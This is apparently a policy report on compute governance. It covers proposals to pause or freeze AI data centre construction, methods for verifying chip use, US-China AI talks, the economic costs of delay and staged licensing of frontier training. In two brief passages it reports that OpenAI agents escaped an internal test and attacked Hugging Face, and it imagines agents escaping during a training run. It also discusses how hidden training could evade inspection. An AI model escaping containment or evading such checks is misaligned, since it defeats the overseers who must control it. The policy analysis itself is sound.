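*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine three kinds of control. Chips would have built-in limits on how much they can calculate or how many can work together. A worldwide register would follow each chip from the factory to its user. Governments would limit chip exports and set production quotas.

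The paper compares the system to income tax. The law sets the rate, employers withhold the money before workers can spend it, and auditors later look for anyone who underpaid. Similarly, a cap inside a chip would prevent most violations, and inspections would find the rest.

The paper gives 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten times the level at which MIRI's ban begins, as an example of a first limit on training. It suggests testing models regularly and lowering the limit whenever a new model matches the previous best with less compute. Officials would not have to predict how quickly methods improve, but they could lower the limit only after someone had trained such a model.

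Production quotas are the closest either plan comes to a joint construction freeze, because they would limit the supply of chips for new data centres. As long as a few countries controlled the chip factories, quotas would slow the growth of compute in every country, including those that had not signed. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of their mechanisms are not ready to use, especially those that require changes to the chips.

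### What inspectors could check

A joint freeze on large construction would be comparatively easy to verify. Outsiders already follow the growth of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia building by building. Infrared images can reveal heat from an undeclared site, and a gigawatt of demand is hard to hide from anyone with electricity grid data. Most advanced chips come from a few factories, so inspectors could compare the number produced with the number they find.

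Finding out what a chip is calculating is much harder. In principle, the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's site could do 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in about seven hours at half their peak speed. An inspector who visited once a month could easily miss a training run that broke MIRI's limit, so someone would have to watch large sites continuously.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce limits on AI chips and rates how close each is to working. The table gives the main examples.

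| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring, inspections on site, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Identity checks on cloud customers, a register of chips, remote checks on where a chip is |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off-switches |
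| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve, chips that cannot join large clusters |

Some of these methods work well only if the operator is honest. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests where the operator cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Power readings alone cannot distinguish training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise a false alarm.

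Checking a chip's location is more promising. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second proves the chip is no more than about 150 kilometres away. A network of several dozen servers could cost less than $1 million over several years. Location checks could expose smuggled chips, but they would not show what the chips were doing.

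To prove how it trained a model, a developer could save copies of the model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trusted and check that they got the same result. In theory, this would show that the training happened as the developer described, without repeating all of it. Researchers have not yet produced a version of this method that is both secure and efficient enough to use.

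A counter inside each chip would be a more direct check. Nvidia's H100 already counts its calculations, but its designers meant the counter for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with it. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version. Replacing enough of the old chips would then take another four years. Even if work began now, the counters would not be widespread before 2032.

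Ansari also warns that it may become too late to build such controls. They depend on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips, which could stop being true by about the time the controls are ready. Some developers already train models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. Those models are much smaller than frontier models, but better versions of the technique would make hidden training easier.

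Proof of compliance need not be perfect. The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot physically stop a country from diverting uranium, but its seals, cameras and inspectors make diversion hard to hide. Ansari thinks AI controls should aim for the same kind of evidence. A country that expected inspectors to catch it cheating would have less reason to try, so its rival could trust it more.

The Fudan researchers are more doubtful, arguing that companies can train models secretly in private data centres, that thousands of firms and laboratories develop AI, and that the technology would pass through several generations before diplomats finished a treaty. The number of developers matters less for frontier models, because few of them have enough chips to train one. The pace of change is a stronger objection to rules about particular models than to limits on chips, which take years to replace.

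Until better hardware exists, an agreement would have to rely on human inspectors. MIRI's plan gives them continuing physical access to the chips, so each government would have to let foreigners into buildings that contain its companies' most valuable secrets. Some of those buildings also support military work. In May the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks.

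A joint construction freeze would need much less intrusive inspection, but China would have a reason to refuse because the freeze would preserve the American lead in compute. A low limit on training would treat the two countries more equally, because both have far more chips than they need to reach it. But that limit would be hard to verify, and the United States would have a reason to refuse it because it would give up the benefit of its larger stock of chips.

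### China's position and the talks with Washington

Chinese leaders publicly support cooperation on AI safety but have not offered to slow down in these talks. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account does not mention a pause or any limit on computing capacity.

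The Fudan researchers write that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities" and that companies cannot bring about a pause unless governments enforce it. This describes a prisoner's dilemma, though it is an academic judgement and not Chinese policy.

Trump seems to see the same game. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A leader who thinks the danger is small and the prize large has little reason to wait, even if China does.

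China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

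On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report of his speech, also quotes him saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Shared testing methods would help with an agreement on training, since both sides would need to be able to recognise a dangerous model. But nothing in the announced agenda would make either country delay a model or forgo a data centre.

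EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements about the incident channel do not explain who will staff it or what happens after an alert. Like any incident-reporting system, the channel can pass on only what a developer has noticed.

Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither government put this into a written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Bessent also said that American companies must keep their technological advantage.

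The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, but it is unclear whether it took place. Three days earlier, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri in a Chinese business publication, proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This would bring the talks closer to safety standards for both countries, but not to a joint halt.

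Disputes over chips make trust harder to build. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the American rule against renting advanced chips abroad, which was issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese officials who already think Washington wants to hold their country back could easily see an American proposal for a joint freeze as another way to do it.

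The incident channel could still matter if it changed what the two governments believe about the danger. A convincing account of an AI system that its own developer could not stop would give both governments reason to think that even the winner of the race might lose control. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss this at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are expected to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

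## What waiting would cost, and who would pay

Even a freeze that China also observed would have drawbacks. Builders and their workers would lose income, and governments would lose the tax on it. People who already use AI would find computing scarcer or more expensive. Better AI would arrive later, as would any benefits it might bring to medicine, science and economic output. But a freeze would spare some people the burdens of living near data centres or sharing a grid with them.

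### Jobs and taxes

The industry's best-known figures are that data centres supported 4.7 million American jobs and $162.7 billion in taxes in 2023. They come from PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025), commissioned by the industry's trade association, the Data Center Coalition. Only 603,900 of those jobs were in the industry itself. The others include jobs at data centres' suppliers and jobs that depend on what data centre and supplier employees spend. PwC estimated them with an input-output model, which uses records of what each industry buys from the others.

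Even the 603,900 figure is broad, because it covers an official category that includes web hosting and data processing firms. More than half of the tax total is personal income tax and social insurance contributions, much of which the same people would pay in other jobs. Property tax, which matters most to local governments, accounted for $18.3 billion of the total.

The next edition, PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), puts the totals for 2024 at 5.5 million jobs and $204.4 billion in taxes. PwC had widened its definition of the industry, and that change alone raised its count of direct jobs in 2023 to just over a million. PwC cautions that its results show activity the industry supports, which is not the same as activity that would disappear without it.

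A freeze would leave existing data centres open, so most of the 5.5 million jobs would not be at risk. PwC attributes 1.7 million of them to capital spending on new buildings and equipment, which supports work for builders and suppliers. Those jobs increased by 611,000 between 2023 and 2024, while jobs running data centres increased by only 300.

Capital spending also accounted for about 29 per cent of the industry's contribution to GDP. If it produced the same share of the industry's taxes, halting it completely in 2024 would have put about $59 billion a year in tax revenue at risk. The loss would have been smaller, since many electricians and engineers would have found other work. Today's figure would be higher because the biggest builders now spend nearly three times as much, though much of that money buys chips made in Taiwan.

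Virginia has more data centres than any other state, but they provide few permanent jobs. PRWeb's press release *Virginia Data Centers Supported 78,140 Jobs and $31.4 Billion in Economic Output* counts about 12,140 operational jobs and 14,240 construction jobs there in 2023. Data centre companies had invested $203 billion in the state, or about $17 million for each operational job. PwC's first report estimates that data centres supported 147,300 jobs in Virginia that year, nearly twice the press release's total of 78,140, partly because PwC includes work for data centres in other states.

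Local tax income is a stronger argument for building. Data centres paid $1 billion to Virginia's local governments in 2022, according to the same press release. Prologis, a property company that develops data centres, says the centres fund 25 to 40 per cent of the budget in some Virginia counties. Those counties would keep taxing existing sites during a freeze. But they tax servers as well as buildings, and servers lose value quickly, so tax income could fall if operators were not allowed to upgrade.

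Many states also exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. An exemption loses a state revenue if the company would have built there anyway, but costs it nothing if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere. PwC's tax totals include only what governments collected, so they leave out the revenue states gave up. Under a national freeze, states would have no reason to outbid one another for new sites. A state that froze construction on its own would save the cost of its exemptions but might lose the property tax to a neighbour.

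### Scarcer computing

PwC does not count what customers gain from using data centres, so its figures leave out a large part of what a freeze would cost. In the earlier example, a one-year freeze leaves a country with 40 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have. If customers spent the same total either way, each unit of compute would cost two and a half times as much. More efficient software would reduce this effect, since the same chips could serve more people.

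In a shortage, a frontier developer could outbid a university or a hospital for the remaining capacity, and AI companies might limit free services to save chips for paying customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the existing capacity and could charge more for it, so a freeze meant to restrain big technology companies would make their existing data centres more valuable.

### Electricity, water and pollution

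Data centres use about 4.5 per cent of American electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects that share to reach 9.5 to 15 per cent by the end of the decade, according to *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026).

The extra demand can raise or lower household bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so it charges $100 per megawatt-hour to cover them. A new data centre buys another million megawatt-hours. If connecting and supplying it adds $50 million a year to the fixed costs, the charge falls to about $95. If it adds $150 million, the charge rises to about $105, and households pay part of the cost of serving the data centre.

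Studies have linked data centres to both lower and higher electricity rates. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?* (2026) reports that the electricity research institute EPRI found that data centre growth modestly reduced average retail rates between 2015 and 2024. The consultancy E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in some counties after their first data centre arrived. Both findings could be right, because a data centre can raise rates nearby while the national average falls. But EPRI's data end in 2024, before most of today's largest sites opened.

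The clearest evidence of harm comes from PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and all or part of 12 other states. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations in advance to be available, and customers bear the cost. The price rose more than ninefold between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2025/26. E3 attributes some of the rise to growing demand, mainly from data centres. In most of the country, prices have tended to rise more slowly where demand grew faster, but Berkeley Lab found that PJM was an exception. A freeze would probably help households most in places like PJM, where demand is growing faster than companies can build power stations.

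Grid upgrades are a separate expense, and by one estimate utilities have charged their customers more than $4 billion for connecting data centres. A freeze would prevent new costs of this kind, but if it stopped a site from opening after a utility had built a power line for it, the utility's other customers might have to pay for the line. Separate rates for data centres, as in New York's bill, could protect households without stopping construction.

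A site's water use depends on how it gets rid of heat. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 2.4 megajoules, so a 1 GW site that relied entirely on evaporation would need about 36 million litres a day, roughly what 115,000 Americans use at home. Chillers that recirculate their water use far less but need more electricity, so a rule that protects a town's water supply can add to the town's power demand.

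If the same site ran all year on an efficient gas plant, it would emit about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than 0.1 per cent of American emissions. Supplying 100 GW of AI data centres this way would raise American emissions by about 7 per cent. A freeze would prevent these emissions only if companies did not build the same sites abroad, where some grids rely more on coal.

### Lenders and investors

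At about $44 billion a gigawatt, the 56.7 GW under construction in the United States would cost roughly $2.5 trillion to finish and equip. A sudden halt would most hurt the owners of half-built sites, who would still owe interest while the sites earned nothing. A builder that had borrowed $10 billion at 7 per cent would owe $700 million a year. Amazon could pay that from its other businesses, but a specialist data centre company might default, and its lenders would share the loss.

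The wider economy would suffer too. PwC estimates that the industry's capital spending supported $267 billion of output in 2024, about 0.9 per cent of American GDP. The federal bill would cut off most of this spending at once. A halt that let companies finish existing projects would give lenders and suppliers more time to adjust, but it would also let much more compute come online.

Continuing to build could make a later crash worse. The biggest builders may spend a trillion dollars in 2027, and if AI then earned less than investors expected, they and their lenders could lose more. Stopping now would limit how much they could lose and, by making compute scarce, protect the value of finished data centres. But if demand keeps growing, the new sites will pay for themselves, and a freeze would cause losses that building would have avoided.

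### When a year's delay is worth it

These economic losses are small compared with a catastrophe that killed everyone. Suppose a freeze costs the average person 1 per cent of one year's income. For someone with 40 years left to live, that is one four-thousandth of their future income. If death would cost them all of it, they should accept the loss if the freeze lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.025 percentage points. Some people, such as construction workers who lost their jobs, would lose far more than the average.

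The delay to better AI could be a much bigger cost. A simple test is that waiting a year is worthwhile if:

fall in the chance of catastrophe > benefit lost through delay + added risk from rivals

All three are shares of the value that a catastrophe would destroy. In the earlier example, a year's wait lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 9 per cent. If rivals' progress adds 0.3 percentage points of risk, the wait is worthwhile only if waiting loses less than 0.7 per cent of that value. Whether the loss is that small depends mainly on whose future counts.

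In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about AI risk for decades, considers only people alive today. He rejects the comparison that Stuart Russell and others make between developing superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die fairly soon without superintelligence.

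He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching it now and never launching it, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

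When people can wait for safety research, the model gives the best delay as:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance of catastrophe from launching now, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months when the chance starts at 20 per cent and more than nine years when it starts at 50 per cent. There is little or no reason to wait if safety progress is very slow, because waiting barely lowers the risk, or very fast, because the risk soon falls enough to launch.

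In the same model, a constant death rate leaves people 40 years to live on average, so one person in 40, or 2.5 per cent, dies during a one-year delay and misses the benefits. If the launch has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected loss from the delay is about 2.2 per cent of the value at stake. To make up for that loss, the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the reduction in the example.

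But this overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom also writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76 per cent of the world's population. That is less than a third of the rate in his model. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive now are young enough to survive a one-year wait. At the actual death rate, that wait would lose only about 0.6 per cent of the value at stake.

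| Whose future counts | Benefit lost in a year | Net gain from waiting in the example |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with the model's death rate | 2.2% | −1.5% |
| People now alive, with the actual death rate | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Future generations as well | Almost 0 | 0.7% |

Counting future generations changes the answer because they would lose far more from extinction than from delay. If humanity could otherwise thrive for a billion years, a one-year delay would take away a billionth of that future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of up to 10 million years.

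Someone who takes this view should worry much more about a pause that never ends. If the pause had a 2 per cent chance of becoming permanent, and a future without advanced AI would be half as valuable, the expected loss would be 1 per cent of the value at stake, which is more than the 0.7 per cent gain. Bostrom warns that a pause could backfire by leading to a permanent ban, a recession or greater conflict, or by coming so early that people refuse to pause again when it would help more.

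### Who bears the cost of delay

The old and the seriously ill have the most to lose from waiting, among people now alive, because they may die before better treatments arrive. Young and healthy people can wait longer for safer AI. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours speed, since the poor and the sick have less to lose and more to gain. His argument assumes that the benefits would reach them, and many expensive treatments today do not.

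He also admits that AI short of superintelligence is unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take more time to spread. That weakens the medical case against a brief freeze, which might delay only the next few generations of models.

In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), economic growth speeds up massively only if AI takes over from people, because human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If so, anyone who wants people to stay in charge should expect advanced AI to raise output less, and would lose less by waiting for it.

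In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom opposes Bostrom's conclusion and calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom published *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online with a note that he had set future generations aside and that the best timing overall would depend on other important factors.

Company leaders may also be poor judges of how long to wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few per cent. It also finds that selfish people who want to survive should accept even bigger risks, because they gain nothing from the later generations whose existence they would endanger.

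### Waiting now or waiting later

A one-year construction freeze would probably delay advanced AI by less than a year, and perhaps by only a few months. A shorter delay would mean fewer lost benefits but also less extra time for safety research, while builders and lenders would still bear the cost of a full year's halt. The value of a freeze would therefore depend largely on whether the extra months came when safety researchers could make good use of them.

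Bostrom thinks a pause would help most once developers have a system ready to become superintelligent but have not yet deployed it widely. Researchers could then study the system itself and use it in their work. He expects the quickest safety gains in the first weeks or months. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that stage quickly and then move slowly towards wide deployment.

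*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for the takeoff period, when AI capabilities rise rapidly. In its main scenario, a month's pause at the start reduces cumulative hazard, the risk added up over time, by 0.117. By the usual formula, that makes survival about 12 per cent more likely than without the pause. From about month 16, a month's pause does more harm than good, because people are already exposed to a dangerous model and little future risk remains for research to prevent. But a later pause could still be better than one at the start if stronger models made safety research much more productive, as Bostrom expects.

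The effect of the pause also depends on how companies use their chips. If they move their research computing power to safety work, the first month reduces cumulative hazard by 0.255, more than twice as much. If they use all their chips to serve customers, safety researchers learn only half as fast as usual. A construction freeze would leave this choice to the companies, and the shortage of chips would give them a reason to put paying customers first.

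## Limiting construction, training or release

A construction freeze still lets companies decide how to use the chips they already have. A government that wants to influence that decision can limit training or release instead, or combine limits at several stages.

| | Construction | Training | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a limit can stop | Growth in computing capacity, for every purpose | New frontier models, before anyone can use or steal them | Misuse by customers and the spread of downloadable models |
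| What it misses | Training on existing chips or abroad | Misuse of models that already exist, and runs too small to count | Accidents during training, tests and internal use |
| How visible a breach is | Easy to see in satellite images and permit records | Hard to see without access to the company's records or chips | Easy to see when the product is public |
| How quickly officials can lift the limit | At once, but new capacity takes months or years to arrive | Within days | Within days |
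| How easily they can withdraw a permission | Hard once the owner has spent the money | Fairly easy: the company can stop the run or lock the model away | Easy for a model the company hosts, impossible for downloaded copies |

A limit on release would not have applied to the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. A limit on training could have prevented the attack only if it also covered tests and internal use.

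Rules about release are easier to write and enforce, and companies already organise much of their legal compliance around release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, mainly covers models released to outsiders. The Civitas Institute reports that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, has said the United States may need a process like drug approval for new models.

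A release rule can also be weaker than it sounds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed scheme in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model before the evaluation was finished. If the deadline were 60 days and a proper evaluation took 90, the scheme would delay releases by two months without establishing whether the models were safe.

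### Lock-in

The best reason to act at the construction stage is that a technology gets harder to change once people depend on it, as Collingridge argued. Debt, contracts and politics all contribute to this difficulty.

A company that borrows the full $44 billion for a one-gigawatt site at 7 per cent owes about $3 billion a year in interest. If the site's $30 billion of computing hardware lasts five years, it also loses $6 billion in value a year, whether or not the company uses it. The site has to earn about $25 million a day just to cover these two costs, so its owner will fight any rule that leaves the chips idle. Customers who have reserved capacity and utilities that have built power lines will probably side with the owner.

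Lock-in can start before a site opens. Maine's governor vetoed her state's moratorium but said she would have signed it if it had exempted one data centre that officials had already approved, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. The whole economy can also come to depend on construction. The Associated Press reports that building AI data centres drives much of American economic growth, and that technology shares fell in the week of the midterms partly because investors feared construction would slow.

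These pressures would be weaker against a limit on training than against a halt to all AI computing. A data centre barred from training new frontier models could still earn money by serving customers with existing ones, unlike a nuclear plant that is not allowed to run. Final training runs probably took only about 5 per cent of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so under a rule against new ones the company could still use most of its chips to earn money. Investors would still object to a long ban, because they are funding sites in the expectation that better models will bring in far more revenue.

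### Would a halt persuade the industry to accept a law?

Some supporters see a construction halt mainly as a bargaining tool. They expect companies to accept a safety law in return for permission to build if complying would cost them less than a continued halt.

The owner of a half-built site has a financial reason to accept safety rules in exchange for ending a halt on construction. An owner who has borrowed and spent $22 billion at 7 per cent pays about $1.5 billion a year in interest while work is stopped. OpenAI estimates that its new safety monitoring uses computing equal to about 20 per cent of the inference it monitors. If a law required such monitoring on a tenth of a finished site's chips, it would use about 2 per cent of the site's capacity, which is worth $180 million of the site's $9 billion annual cost. Within about six weeks, a halt would cost the owner more than a year of monitoring.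 But most state pauses exempt approved projects, so they put little of this pressure on companies. A full safety law would also cost more than monitoring alone, especially if it delayed new models.

Companies would also like one national law instead of many state laws. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, proposes a trade of this kind in *AI doesn't need a regulator, it needs a referee*. CAISI would define the best safety practices for each category of risk, and a company whose model met them would gain protection from liability under state law for that category.

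Supporters of a halt also have reasons to settle. Halts expire, governors change their minds, and developers move. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis to argue for a federal halt. A binding safety law would also address this problem, because it would apply wherever the company built.

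The two sides disagree about whether federal protections must be in place before Congress overrides state laws. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says states should keep their full authority until Congress "enacts and implements a truly strong federal framework". Even then, the group would let Congress override state laws only in areas tied to national security, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies would be subject to the federal law for some time before they got relief from state laws.

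Any deal would also need votes from both parties. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, written before the midterms, said that Republicans who wanted to block state AI laws needed seven Democratic senators to get past a filibuster. It described a compromise as possible but no law as the most likely result. Even in the new Congress, Democrats will need Republican votes to pass most bills, and Trump could veto them.

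The biggest weakness of the bargaining argument is that the officials who can halt construction want something other than rules about AI models in return. Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, told the Associated Press that he was considering rules on water and energy disclosure, community support and household bills. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities that host its data centres and asked lawmakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds". Companies can satisfy governors like Crowley by paying for power lines and recycling water. Construction would then resume, and the governors would have used up their leverage without getting any rule about AI models.

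The federal bill ties construction to an AI safety law, but its other conditions make a settlement harder to reach. A halt would be a better bargaining tool if it ended as soon as Congress passed one specific safety law that companies could accept. The risk for supporters would then be that the industry would build its data centres and later lobby to weaken the law. They could reduce this risk by asking for permits to be granted in stages instead of a single, permanent end to the halt.

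### Critics who want more control over AI

Free-market groups oppose construction bans. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls a moratorium "a misguided policy sledgehammer" that could hold back innovation without settling disputes over power and water. The federal bill is open to this criticism because it would stop a weather agency's supercomputer as well as a frontier developer's training cluster.

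Some people who want governments to do more about AI also object to moratoriums. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, a commentary from the centrist Brookings Institution, Turner Lee and West stress the need to hold companies accountable. The permit pause in Texas supports the claim in their title, since the public learned little from two months of waiting.

*Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, an article in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, calls a moratorium "a massive strategic blunder". Supporters of a moratorium want to stop wealth from concentrating, but according to the article, it would make the problem worse. Scarcity could, for example, enrich the owners of existing data centres and make it harder for newcomers to challenge them. This is a serious objection to a long freeze. A freeze of a few months would have a smaller effect, and a tax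 on existing capacity could recover some of the owners' gains.

Some people who fear extinction from AI worry that a data centre moratorium could backfire politically. They expect the public to see it as a complaint about water and electricity, whatever its sponsors intend. If AI safety becomes associated with weak environmental arguments and left-wing populism, they argue, Republicans may reject stronger measures later. They would rather put their political effort into domestic safety rules and a treaty against superintelligence. Some concede that the bill could still help by making a pause a respectable idea, even if Congress never passed it.

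Evidence for this worry from the 2026 elections is mixed. Majorities in both Republican and Democratic states opposed a new data centre where they lived, and a Republican helped found the protest group in Lubbock, Texas. But Democrats spent more than three times as much as Republicans on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and most of the new governors who promise pauses are Democrats. The prediction about local grievances looks better supported. For example, Texas's new agriculture commissioner, who credits his victory partly to the data centre issue, spoke to the Associated Press about ranchers' water.

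### Letting companies build under conditions

Governments have options between banning construction and leaving it alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes rules that become stricter as a company uses more compute to train a model. Belfield writes that governments would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but often learn about them only after training. Governments can measure compute beforehand, and a high threshold exempts all but the five to ten companies that can afford frontier training runs.

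Belfield uses the common threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and describes four sets of duties that governments could tighten over time:

- Companies notify the government of a planned frontier run. Later they also submit a risk assessment, and eventually they need approval before starting, as they already do for a rocket launch.
- They report how they protect the model from theft. Later they have to meet set security standards.
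- They report their large data centres. Later auditors receive regular usage reports and inspect the sites.
- They share their safety test results. Later outside bodies run the tests, and a regulator decides whether the company may release the model.

Companies would comply mainly to keep their access to chips, since a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. Belfield thinks governments could enforce this because so few firms make the chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He would apply the same condition to other countries, which could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. The Sanders bill's export ban is similar, but it would also require those countries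 to pass laws on jobs and wealth.

Withholding chips, like a construction freeze, limits new compute but doesn't affect chips that companies already own. Unlike a freeze, it lets companies that follow the rules keep growing. The threshold is a weaker part of the plan. Belfield wants it to rise over time so that it keeps applying only to the largest training runs. But training methods are also becoming more efficient, so a rising threshold would exempt increasingly capable models. He accepts that his plan would be much less useful if frontier AI no longer needed huge concentrations of chips, either because algorithms improved or because training could be spread across many sites.

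### The example of nuclear reactors

American regulators have long been able to license the construction of a nuclear reactor separately from its operation. Under the older of their two licensing procedures, a utility first gets a construction permit based on a preliminary safety analysis. It applies for an operating licence later, when it can describe the finished plant in detail, and it may not load fuel until it has that licence. In 1989 regulators added a procedure that combines both permissions, partly because companies did not want to finish a plant and then find they could not use it.

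The owner of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island finished its reactor in the 1980s at a cost of about $6 billion, but state and county officials would not support an emergency evacuation plan. The reactor ran only for low-power tests and never entered commercial service, and electricity customers paid for much of it. Shoreham is evidence against the strongest version of the lock-in argument, because officials stopped the plant after its owner had spent billions finishing it. It also shows the risk of financing a building before its owner has permission to use it.

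Critics of nuclear regulation would warn against copying it for AI. The Abundance Institute's *The New Atomic Age* (2025) blames outdated rules for the nuclear industry's decline and points out that a Connecticut reactor was once built in about five years for about $1 billion in today's money. It particularly criticises the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", because that standard has no natural end point. An AI licence that required risk to be as low as possible would have the same fault, so a licence would need a fixed standard that a company could meet.

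Data centres also have no clear point at which they become dangerous, as a nuclear reactor does when it is loaded with fuel. They open in stages, and an operator can switch from serving customers to training a model overnight. A single operating licence for the building would therefore be too crude, and regulators would have to set separate conditions for what the operator does inside it.

### How a one-gigawatt site would pass

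Suppose a company wants to build a site with one gigawatt of IT power in four equal stages. It first applies for a construction permit. State and local authorities check its plans for power, water and noise, while a federal regulator checks that inspectors will have access and that the operator can disconnect the training clusters from the internet. The permit states that it does not give the company the right to train frontier models, so lenders know from the start to count only on income from other uses.

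The chips for each stage cost about $7.5 billion. Before the supplier delivers them, the regulator confirms that the company has reported its incidents and corrected any faults that auditors found. A company that trains a model without approval in stage one would not get the chips for stage two. The regulator's leverage weakens as the site fills up, and after the last delivery it would have to rely on fines, licence suspension or the company's need to replace old chips.

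Even if the site were built in stages, the first 250 MW would be enough for frontier training. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, it would power about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which could do 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in about eight days at half their peak speed. The basic operating licence would therefore allow the company to serve existing models and run small experiments, but any run above the threshold would need separate approval.

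To get that approval, the company would submit evidence that the run was acceptably safe. The regulator would have a fixed time to decide. If it missed the deadline, the run still could not start, which avoids the loophole in the CAISI scheme. During the run, auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips to check whether they were doing unreported work, without learning what the chips were computing. The company would need further reviews before its staff used the model and before it sold access to customers.

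If agents escaped during the run, the regulator could suspend that approval and let the rest of the site continue. Leaving the whole site idle for 11 days would cost the owner about $275 million. If the run used a tenth of the chips, stopping it for the same period would cost about $27 million, or less if the owner moved those chips to paying customers. A regulator is much more likely to suspend one run than to shut the whole site at ten times the cost.

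No American agency has these powers. The scheme would also depend on officials who could judge the evidence and a president who let them refuse approval. A president who wanted the fastest buildout could appoint a regulator who approved everything. A construction ban written into law would leave less room for discretion.

### The developers' pauses in 2026

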